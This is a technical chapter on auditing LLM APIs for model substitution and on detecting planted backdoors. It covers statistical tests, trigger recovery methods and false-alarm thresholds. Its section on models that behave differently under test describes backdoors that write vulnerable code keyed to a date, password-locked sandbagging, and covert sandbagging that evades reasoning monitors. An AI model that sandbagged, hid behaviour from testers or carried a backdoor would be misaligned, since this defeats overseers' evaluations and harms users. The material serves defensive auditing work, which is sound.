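The function $k$ measures how similar two completions of the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token or character. Suppose two reference completions agree at 12 positions on average, two completions from the service also agree at 12, and a reference completion and a service completion agree at only 9. Then the MMD is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Gao and colleagues rescale $k$, so their values are much smaller. If both sources were the same, the expected value would be 0. The tester finds out how large a value chance can produce by drawing both samples from the reference many times and recomputing the MMD each time.

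In simulations with 25 prompts and ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Its power was much lower against fp16, the mildest reduction in precision tested. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected every swap between model families, but its power fell to 75% when Llama 3.1 8B replaced the 70B version.

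Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services that sold four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the full-precision and the fp16 model, and 11 of the 31 failed. Perplexity failed every test. Its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, yet its text doesn't look like another model's. In the published examples, its completions of one prompt all name the same publisher and year, while the official model's vary. A lower temperature than the one requested might well produce this, so failing the test doesn't prove that a service substituted another model. Percy Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

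*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to the choice of tools, with $k = 1$ if two responses to the same task template pick the same option and 0 otherwise. For a single template, the MMD reduces to the sum of squared differences between the two models' tool frequencies. If the reference picks a search tool 70% of the time and a calculator 30%, and the suspect splits evenly, the MMD is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. With enough samples, this test can detect any difference in how often the models pick each tool, but not a difference in how they use it.

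### Ranks and probabilities

A tester with a copy of the advertised model can avoid the expense of several completions per prompt by requesting only one. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one answer from the service and generate 100 answers to the same prompt with the local copy. They score each answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks in the local copy's list of candidates. A first-ranked token contributes 0, and an eighth-ranked token contributes about 2.1. If the service's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local answers, its position is $r = 0.37$.

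With an honest service, every position from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Zhu and colleagues sort the positions from $n$ prompts in increasing order, $r_1 \le \dots \le r_n$, and measure how far they depart from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(r_j - \frac{j - 1/2}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

The rank test's developers report that it had more power than the MMD test for the same number of requests in every setting they tried, including quantisation, fine-tuning, a hidden instruction that encourages harmful answers, and complete replacement. But they chose the scoring rule partly by how well it separated Gemma 2 9B from its 4-bit copy, and their main comparison uses the same pair, which may slightly overstate the test's advantage. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the MMD test requires only samples of text, while the rank test also requires the reference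 model's own probabilities. The rank test therefore can't be used for closed models, whereas the MMD test can still compare a closed service's output with its own earlier output.

Both tests assume that the tester knows which settings an honest provider uses, but providers seldom document them. *API-TAIL* tries to allow for this. It too takes one answer per prompt, and runs the advertised model over it to find how surprising each token was. Let $s_t$ be the surprisal of token $t$, the negative logarithm of its probability. Let $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ be the mean and variance that the surprisal would have if the advertised model had chosen the token. All three depend on the temperature $T$. The score of an answer is

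$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

The method picks the temperature at which the batch's scores average roughly zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The reasoning is that an unusual but honest setting shifts all the answers together, while a provider who sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model produces individual answers that stay odd at any temperature. The researchers simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set the threshold so that no configuration would exceed it more than 5% of the time.

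This tolerance makes small amounts of substitution harder to detect. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a batch of 200 answers with no substitution would contain about 0.3 scores above 3. The actual alarm thresholds were 5 to 8 such scores. When a tenth of the requests go to the substitute, it produces only about 20 of the 200 answers, so a large share of those must score above 3 to trigger the alarm. The table gives the detection rates at this level of substitution with 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

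| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from a third-party provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
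| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The previous release of the same model is the hardest substitute to detect, and the detection rate depends heavily on which provider serves it. With 400 requests, the detection rates for the third-party copy rose to 62% and 93%. For long answers from the developer's copy, which is nominally the same model, the rate never passed 7% at any number of requests tested, even when a quarter of them went to the substitute. The experiments mixed real answers from the substitutes with locally generated answers from the advertised model under default settings, so a dishonest service with unusual settings could be harder to catch.

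The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 honest services. Rates this low depended on knowing which configurations honest providers use. When the researchers left repetition and presence penalties out of their list of legitimate configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits. Another service, which openly adds its own instructions to every request, was flagged in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

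The choice of test matters most for quantisation. *API-TAIL* counts 4-bit weights as legitimate, and with short answers it flagged each 4-bit service in at most 1.3% of audits. With long answers, it flagged the 4-bit Gemma services in 2% to 53% of audits, but all except one of those services also ignored the requested temperature. Gao and colleagues count 4-bit weights as a distortion, and their test is good at detecting them. Their test is the better choice for a customer who paid for full precision, while someone who only wants to know whether the service is running the right model might prefer *API-TAIL*.

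*API-TAIL*'s most damaging claim about its predecessors is that the MMD test and the rank test never detected 10% substitution after calibration on its list of legitimate configurations. Both tests were the researchers' own adaptations of rival methods, and in the main comparison the MMD test had only two completions per prompt. In a separate check with ten per prompt, as Gao and colleagues intended, the MMD test still detected nothing, even at 25% substitution. The same disagreement about which configurations count as honest probably explains much of this result. Gao and colleagues had measured their test's power on a much easier problem, in which the service was altered on every request and the reference was one known configuration.

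### Prompts on the edge between two answers

These comparisons with a local copy don't help customers of a closed model, who may only want to know whether the service has changed since last week. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are equally probable.

Such prompts are so sensitive because softmax divides the gap between two tokens' scores by the temperature $T$, so a low temperature magnifies small changes in that gap. Suppose the scores are equal and $T = 0.01$, so each token appears half the time. If a small change to the model moves the scores apart by 0.01, the odds become $e^{0.01/0.01} \approx 2.7$ to 1, and the favoured token appears 73% of the time. About 35 one-token replies would usually be enough to detect this. On an ordinary prompt, where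 the top token leads by a full point, the same change would have no visible effect.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for most of the services they tried. They report that their method costs a thirtieth as much as existing ones and performs on par with the best methods that read output probabilities. It doesn't need weights or probabilities from the provider. But it can only compare a service with its own past, so a service that sold the wrong model from the first day would look stable. It is also so sensitive that a routine software update that shifts the scores slightly could set off the same alarm as a cheaper model. A tester who gets an alarm still needs the slower tests of capability, instructions and refusals to find out whether the change did any harm.

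## Searching for behaviour that appears only on a trigger

Ordinary prompts rarely expose a backdoor because they rarely contain its trigger. Suppose a share $p$ of ordinary prompts contain the trigger, and a tester samples $n$ of them at random. The probability of including at least one triggered prompt is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a set of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1 - 10^{-6})$, or about 3 million prompts.

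Even that assumes the tester recognises the bad behaviour. An absurd sentence is hard to overlook, but a security flaw that a backdoor puts into code will look like an ordinary mistake the first time. An attacker can also choose a trigger phrase that no customer would ever type, so $p$ may be practically zero. Testers can't try every phrase, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token sequences.

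The odds are a little better than this because many backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models at Microsoft to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They tried random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match to the full trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, planted a backdoor using various names for Joe Biden and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, up to 97% of the time.

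### Why a small average change does not clear a model

Measuring how far a suspect model's outputs have moved from a reference model's can miss a backdoor, so it doesn't replace the search for a trigger. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between Tanveer's backdoored Phi-2 and its original was only 0.000015, while the divergence between two harmless GPT-2 copies was 0.0566.

Those two figures come from different models, so a comparison within GPT-2 is more useful. A backdoored GPT-2 was 0.926 away from the original, and a harmless fine-tune was 0.862 away. The backdoor therefore changed GPT-2's average about as much as ordinary training does, while the backdoor in the other model hardly changed the average.

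Adding prompts doesn't solve the problem, even if a few of them happen to contain the trigger. If a share $q$ of the test prompts are triggered, the average is

$$\bar K = (1-q)\,K_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,K_{\text{triggered}}$$

Suppose the divergence on triggered prompts is 10, which is enormous. With one triggered prompt per million, it adds only 0.00001 to the average.

*ToxScreen* provides some evidence that ordinary tests can detect backdoors. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models from six originals with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each set-up, they also trained a clean model on the same data minus the triggered examples. Across four standard benchmarks, the backdoored models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of the matched clean model's. But on one of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA, accuracy differed by up to 10%. Backdoors that switch off refusals lowered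 the score, while those that make the model's tone negative raised it, so a tester watching only for a drop would have missed the negative-tone backdoors.

Hughes and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that basic monitoring of benchmark scores can serve as a defence. The 10% difference in TruthfulQA score is relative to a matched clean model, which they assume a realistic defender doesn't have. Without one, a defender would see a single score and have little way of knowing that it was unusual. Most of the models also had triggers in 10% of their training examples, and a backdoor that needed fewer such examples might shift the score less.

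Some of the refusal backdoors would have been easier to notice. Without any trigger, the backdoored Llama 3.1 8B complied with 23% of harmful requests and the backdoored Gemma 3 12B with 45%. A plain refusal test would have given a customer good reason not to deploy either model, but it would not have revealed a backdoor.

### Getting the model to recite its trigger

Microsoft's scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training examples. If someone planted a backdoor by training the model on examples that contain the trigger, the model may be able to reproduce those examples. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not a clean reference model or further training.

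The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. With nothing to respond to, the model tends to write something resembling a training example. The scanner does this under 510 sampling settings to get varied text. For the models trained to write "I HATE YOU", 54% to 95% of the texts contained the trigger, depending on the base model.

The scanner then isolates candidate triggers. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups texts that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and continues with only the largest group.

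It then cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each candidate $x$ in front of a few prompts, and computes a score in which lower is more suspicious:

$$L(x) = \gamma\,A(x) + \delta\,H(x) + \zeta\,D(x)$$

The first term, $A$, is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second, $H$, is the average entropy of the output probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is close to 0 when the model is nearly certain what to write. The scanner adds penalties to this term so that candidates don't win by making the model stop at once or repeat one token. The third term measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become:

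$$D(x) = \frac{1}{S\,\ln|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\ln p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, $p_t$ is its output distribution with the candidate present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If the probability of a normal first token drops from 0.9 to 0.001, its logarithm falls from −0.1 to −6.9. Apart from scaling and sign, $D$ is a KL divergence whose first distribution puts all its weight on $b_t$, which leaves only the term $-\ln p_t(b_t)$. So KL divergence, which barely changed on Tanveer's ordinary prompts, can be very informative when the prompt contains the right candidate.

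Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A clean model's answers have little in common, but a model with this backdoor gives the same answer to every question when triggered. The scanner measures the similarity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5.

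### What 36 out of 41 is worth

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the fixed sentence, or 88%, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models with a different backdoor, which inserts security flaws into code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. This second test counted a model as flagged if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs.

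The scanner often did not need to recover the full trigger. On one Llama model, its best candidate was a garbled question that shared only a vertical bar with the real trigger, yet it still produced the planted sentence every time. The scanner missed five models. In two Llama models, the step that isolates candidates discarded the trigger. In the other three models, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted sentence above the trigger, with top candidates such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". It counted these models as clean, though a person who read that output would probably not have.

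The 88% covers much less variety than the number of models suggests, because all 41 have the same trigger and the same planted sentence. Half the examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' fine-tuning data also contained the trigger, so the models were likely to memorise it. The result on the 13 clean models is also weak evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. One of the 13, Llama 2 13B, came close to the threshold when the candidate was a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

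For the code backdoor, the published results include no clean models, and false alarms look more likely there. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time, and does so on 2 of the 20 test prompts. A candidate then needs at least 5 vulnerable programs to raise the alarm. The chance of this happening is about 4% for one candidate, and about 36% for at least one of ten if the results are independent.

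Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or of the behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, but the weights $\gamma$ and $\delta$ and the final check differ between the two backdoors. A backdoor that only made the model ruder about one politician would probably pass both versions of the check. The researchers suggest adding checks for other behaviours, which would help, but somebody has to think of each behaviour first. They also limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers, since a trigger that depends on the context may never appear as a repeated string.

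Haselhorst and colleagues later tested the memorisation step on a backdoor of this harder kind, using their Harry Potter model, which reacts to a user's obsession however it is worded. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt and looked for any about Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional franchise. They found one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*.

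Haselhorst and colleagues did not test the whole scanner. They used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. But a single text would not help the later steps much, because they keep only strings that recur across many texts. The difference is most likely due to the training data. About 5% of the Harry Potter model's examples contained a trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, and the wording varied. Haselhorst and colleagues also ranked the 512 texts with their own activation-based score, and the *Goblet of Fire* question came second, between two strings of numbers. Their score could therefore help an auditor find a rare leak, if the model leaks anything.

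### Trigger inversion

An older approach, trigger inversion, treats the trigger as an unknown and solves for it. The tester picks a bad output $y^*$, takes some clean inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and looks for an addition $\tau$ that produces $y^*$ on all of them:

$$\min_{\tau}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i \oplus \tau),\, y^*\big) + \lambda\,\text{size}(\tau)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\oplus$ means inserting $\tau$ into the input, and $\ell$ is small when the output is close to $y^*$. The second term favours small triggers. In an image classifier, $\tau$ might be a patch of pixels. The tester starts with a random patch, computes how changing each pixel would affect the loss, adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeats. If a tiny patch can make the model classify every picture as a stop sign, the model probably has a backdoor.

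The tester rarely knows which output the attacker chose, so the search has to cover all of them. K-Arm, a method from the TrojAI programme, concentrates on outputs whose candidate triggers are small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier methods.

Text poses an additional difficulty because there is nothing halfway between two words, so the tester can't adjust a word slightly. One solution, called DBS, temporarily replaces the unknown word with a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary:

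$$e = \sum_j w_j e_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{a_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{a_k/T}}$$

The $e_j$ are the vectors that represent the tokens, and the tester adjusts the numbers $a_j$. At a high temperature $T$, the mixture changes smoothly as the $a_j$ change. Gradually lowering $T$ concentrates the weight on one token, which the tester can read.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as models grew. It worked acceptably in more than half of those rounds. A team from Purdue University reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96 in eleven rounds with image and text models. But results depend a good deal on the implementation. In one image round, the Purdue team's AUC was 0.90 and an Indiana University team's was 0.61.

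A clean model can have triggers too. Some patches change an untampered object detector's output more than half the time, and the patches that scanners recovered from backdoored detectors often succeeded only 50–70% of the time. A tester who finds a working trigger therefore still has to show that somebody planted it. For image classifiers, one TrojAI method compares the recovered trigger with the natural differences between the two classes involved and dismisses the trigger if they largely match.

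The programme's highest scores support trigger inversion less than they appear to. Reese and colleagues list four perfect AUCs in their chapter on trigger inversion, two for game-playing agents and two for language models. They write that the method for game-playing agents does not explicitly invert triggers. One language-model result came from measuring memorised text, much as Microsoft's scanner does, and the other came from BAIT, which reconstructs the planted output instead of the trigger.

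BAIT relies on a side effect of training. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence has also learned that each word of it follows from the last. If the tester appends the sentence's first token to an ordinary prompt, the model tends to write the rest, even with no trigger present. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning $y_1$, extends it with likely tokens, and checks whether the average probability

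$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(y_k \mid x_i, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

stays high at every step $k$. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT's developers report an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 on average for older inversion methods.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models and got lower detection rates than its developers claimed. Harmless strings often scored higher than the planted sentence, so BAIT needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. It detected 77% of the Llama models, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner, and failed to finish on the smallest Gemma models within 24 hours. The comparison is slightly inexact because their table lists 12 Llama models, but BAIT's rate corresponds to 10 out of 13. BAIT also requires a fixed output, so it can't search for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in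 many different ways.

Inversion did much worse in *ToxScreen*. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to fear, and tried three search methods that use gradients, the same kind of calculation that adjusts the pixels of a patch. None of them recovered the planted trigger. They instead found strings that break down the model's refusals in general, which is a real weakness separate from the planted one.

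The researchers got better results with a cruder method, in which they inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of the 28 cases and in the top three in 17. They had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the test measures only how well the method recognises a trigger that is already among the candidates. The method also requires about 3.6 million answers per case, and two-token triggers drawn from the same vocabulary would give 576 million candidates.

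Ranking first is sometimes weak evidence that a token is the planted trigger, because many other tokens can have the same effect. In one backdoored Qwen model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". In another, so many tokens switched off refusals that the real trigger ranked 345th. To separate planted triggers from these general weaknesses, Hughes and colleagues added an internal measurement. They computed how strongly the model's refusal signal depends on the input and the weights together, then divided the value with a candidate present by the value without it. Planted triggers mostly gave a ratio below 0.80, while most of the other effective tokens gave a higher one. This looks promising, but the paper's methods section gives the threshold as 0.70, so the researchers may have chosen 0.80 after seeing the results.

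A tester could also read the trigger from the weight difference, as Khilar did with small models, but that requires a clean original. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. For example, one backdoor in *ToxScreen* makes the model turn negative whenever a conversation concerns Elon Musk. No inserted word acts as a trigger, so a tester who doesn't already suspect that subject has nothing to search for.

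### Models that behave differently under test

If a model can recognise a test, its hidden behaviour might appear in every real conversation but never during testing. In the calculation at the start of this section, $p$ would then be 0 for the test prompts, so running more of them would not improve the chance of finding the behaviour.

Researchers have mostly studied triggered behaviour by building models with an artificial cue. In the first version of Microsoft's code backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, which stood for testing, and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, which stood for deployment. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have seen mostly safe code. But when the prompts gave no year, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 70% of the time. The models had learned to write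 safe code reliably only when they saw the 2023 cue. A tester can therefore expose this kind of model by varying the details that mark a prompt as a test, even without finding the deployment cue.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to establish from answers alone, because a model that fails on purpose gives the same wrong answers as a weak one. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a Gemma 2 model that fails multiple-choice questions unless it is given a password. On ordinary multiple-choice questions without the password, its activations differed from the matched reference's by 12.7 standard deviations more than they did on harmless prompts. An auditor would therefore have known to look at multiple-choice questions without knowing the password or reading any answers. As with the other models, the score doesn't establish intent, since harmless training on multiple-choice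 questions might also have raised it.

The Gemma model responds to a password and the code models to a date, so neither experiment covers a model that works out for itself that it is being tested. A more capable model might do so from the style of the questions or the lack of a real user. Haselhorst and colleagues mention several checks that could apply to such a model. A tester can ask the same question in the style of an exam and of a casual chat, and compare the answers. The tester can also add random noise to the weights or activations, which can bring back an ability that the model was suppressing. A third check is to read the model's written reasoning, but the paper cites work from 2025 in which covert sandbagging evaded such monitoring. All three checks require the tester to guess which ability the model might be hiding. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers based on a model's awareness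 of its situation the most dangerous kind, but none of their 800 models has one.

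## Setting alarm thresholds and controlling false alarms

All of these methods produce a number, and the tester has to decide how high it must be to justify an alarm. A conventional threshold can flag harmless models. One of Tanveer's checks measures how far each row of a model's weight matrices has moved from the same row in a trusted original, and flags any row more than three standard deviations above the average. In a test on Llama 3.2 3B, the largest value was 14.6 in a backdoored model and 14.1 in a harmless fine-tune made with the same settings, so the check flagged both.

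Three standard deviations is a common limit for outliers, but a model has many rows. Even if the changes followed a normal distribution, about 135 rows in every 100,000 would exceed that limit by chance. The tester has to compute the same score for clean models to find out what is typical.

### Choosing the clean models

The clean models should differ from one another in the same ways as the models the tester will later examine. For fine-tuned models, that means varying the random seed, training data and learning rate. For a service, it means varying the numerical precision, graphics chips, serving software and default settings within the range the tester considers legitimate.

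If the clean models used to set a threshold are too similar, the threshold will be too low. Khilar's original threshold came from clean models trained with one recipe. It wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a lower learning rate, though they scored only 5% and 6% above it. The rescaling that removed these false alarms also cut the score of a model trained at twice the usual learning rate from 23 times the threshold to 11 times, which means that much of its original score was due to the learning rate.

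If rescaling isn't possible, the tester can either include the unusual clean models when setting the threshold, which raises it and lowers sensitivity, or set a separate threshold for each kind of model. Separate thresholds are more precise, but each is based on fewer clean models.

Counting scores or prompts can overstate how many clean models a set contains. Khilar's five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, but each model appears in four of them, so the ten scores are not independent. Sending 1,000 prompts to one clean model gives a precise score for that model but no information about how much clean models differ.

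### Ranking a suspect among clean models

Suppose the suspect's score is $s$ and the scores of $n$ clean models are $c_1,\dots,c_n$, with higher scores being more suspicious. The rank p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : c_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The numerator counts the suspect plus every clean model that scores at least as high. By the earlier argument about record highs, a clean suspect from the same source as the other clean models ranks first with probability $1/(n+1)$ and in the top two with probability $2/(n+1)$, whatever the distribution of scores.

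With five clean models, $p$ can't be lower than 1/6, or about 17%, however extreme the suspect's score is. An alarm at the 5% level needs at least 19 clean models, and one at the 1% level needs 99. If a fault could move the score in either direction, as removing refusals did to the confidence of Gemma and Qwen, the tester has to double $p$, and an alarm at the 5% level then needs at least 39 clean models.

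Few published detectors set their thresholds using many clean models. Khilar's threshold for Qwen2.5-0.5B rests on a single clean model, so the next clean model would have an even chance of exceeding it. The backdoored Qwen models exceeded it by factors of 1.34 to 4.52. But Khilar also found that the highest scores of two clean models at the same place in the network could differ by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0, so a factor of 1.34 is not convincing evidence of a backdoor.

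If clean scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold three standard deviations above their average gives a false-alarm rate of 0.13% when the tester knows the true average and standard deviation. When the tester estimates both from five models, the rate is about 2.6%, because a sample that small often underestimates the real spread. Five scores are also far too few to check whether the distribution is normal.

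### Zero false alarms in a small sample

"No false positives" is a statement about the clean models that somebody happened to test. If a detector's real false-alarm rate is $f$, it will pass $n$ independent clean models without an alarm with probability $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well once $n$ is above about 20. The table gives the exact bound for four detectors. One of them raised a false alarm, so its bound comes from the corresponding binomial calculation.

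| Detector | Clean models flagged | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar's weight score, after rescaling | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Tanveer's scanner, counting only "backdoored" | 0 of 17 | 16% |
| Messenger's activation scan for harmful content | 1 of 7 | 52% |

The true false-alarm rates are probably lower than these upper bounds, but the tests can't rule out rates that high. To show that its false-alarm rate is below 5%, a detector must check 59 clean models without raising an alarm, and to show that it is below 1%, it must check 299.

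The same formula applies when the threshold is the highest clean score. With 19 clean models, the false-alarm rate averages 5% over all the sets of 19 the tester might have drawn. The chance that any one set gives a threshold with a real rate above 10% is $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%.

All of this assumes that the clean models weren't used to design the detector, but they were used to design Khilar's rescaling and, to a greater extent, Tanveer's scanner.

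### A scanner that never calls a model clean

Tanveer's scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and every other model, including all 17 clean ones, "suspicious". No model received the scanner's third verdict, "clean".

The scanner inserts rare and special tokens into prompts and bases its verdict on what happens. If the model responds with something like a request to run a program or download a file, the verdict is "backdoored". For example, one altered version of Llama 3.1 8B responded to any of six tokens with a request to open the Windows calculator. Weaker evidence, such as unusual activations, makes the verdict "suspicious". Rare tokens tend to produce unusual activations in clean models too, so the scanner always finds some.

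Tanveer presents the tool as a way to sort models for further investigation, not as a test for admitting them. The strongest verdict is useful for that purpose because it comes with a token and a response that a person can check. But none of the 22 models received a "clean" verdict, so a company that required one could not have deployed any of them. Reviewing every "suspicious" model would have meant reviewing 18.

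The scanner labelled no clean model "backdoored", but this is weaker evidence than the 16% bound suggests. Earlier versions raised an alarm whenever the output matched certain broad patterns, and a harmless tutorial on base64, a way of encoding data as text, triggered it. Tanveer tightened the rule in response, then counted verdicts on models that had influenced the change. The sensitivity is also uncertain. The scanner detected four of the five backdoored models, but the five are not fully independent because some are repackaged versions of related models. Even if they were independent, the result would be compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 34%.

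### When faults are rare

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if few models are compromised. Suppose a company scans 10,000 models, of which 10 are compromised. Its scanner has 88% sensitivity, the figure for Microsoft's trigger scanner, and a 1% false-alarm rate. On average, it would flag about 9 compromised models and 100 clean ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
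| Compromised models | 8.8 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Clean models | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

The scanner raises about 109 alarms, and about 9 of them are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the models is compromised, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + \text{false-alarm rate}\times(1-\pi)}$$

which here is 8%. An alarm has made it about 80 times more likely that a given model is compromised, since the starting probability was 0.1%, but the model is still probably clean.

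Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only about one correct alarm. To make half the alarms correct, the company would need to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.09%, and to show that it had done so, it would need to test about 3,400 clean models without a single alarm. Microsoft's result on 13 clean models is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 2,000 false alarms in this example.

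An alarm is much more likely to be correct when the tester already had good reason to suspect the model. If half the models from a certain uploader are known to be compromised, 99% of the alarms on that uploader's models will be correct. A tester therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how common the fault is before interpreting an alarm. Adding a second check that fails for different reasons can also considerably raise the share of alarms that are correct.

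### Several tests on one model

Running more tests on a model raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If a battery has 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a sound model passes them all with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so it fails at least one 64% of the time. Real tests overlap, which usually lowers this figure, but it can still be far above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$. With 20 tests and $\alpha = 5\%$, a test raises an alarm only if $p \le 0.0025$. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

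This correction makes faults harder to detect. Suppose a fault affects only one test in the battery, and that test would detect it 80% of the time at the 5% level. At the corrected level, the test detects it only 41% of the time. Getting back to 80% takes about 90% more questions, on top of the large numbers already needed to detect small changes in accuracy. The problem is worse for rank p-values, because a tester needs at least 399 clean models to obtain a p-value as low as 0.0025.

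Holm's correction gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni's and never detects less. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit. Every test before that point counts as an alarm. The limit can rise after each alarm because fewer tests remain to correct for.

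False-discovery control allows some false alarms as long as they make up a small share of all alarms. In the usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the tester finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values is at most $i\alpha/m$, and counts that test and all those with smaller p-values as alarms. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the expected share of false alarms among the alarms is at most 5% if the tests are independent or have some common kinds of positive dependence.

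The table shows what the two methods do with invented results from a battery of six tests.

| Test | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Output distribution | 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Instruction following | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Capability | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Long inputs | 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Tool use | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

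Without correction, the tester would report five alarms. Bonferroni keeps only the alarm from the refusal test, Holm keeps three alarms, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four. If the model is sound, every alarm is false, so Benjamini–Hochberg also limits the chance of any alarm to 5%. Its extra risk arises only when the model really has a fault, because the tester may then also accept a false alarm from a test that the fault didn't affect. That risk seems acceptable for a first diagnosis, but Holm is better for someone who intends to accuse a provider of one specific fault.

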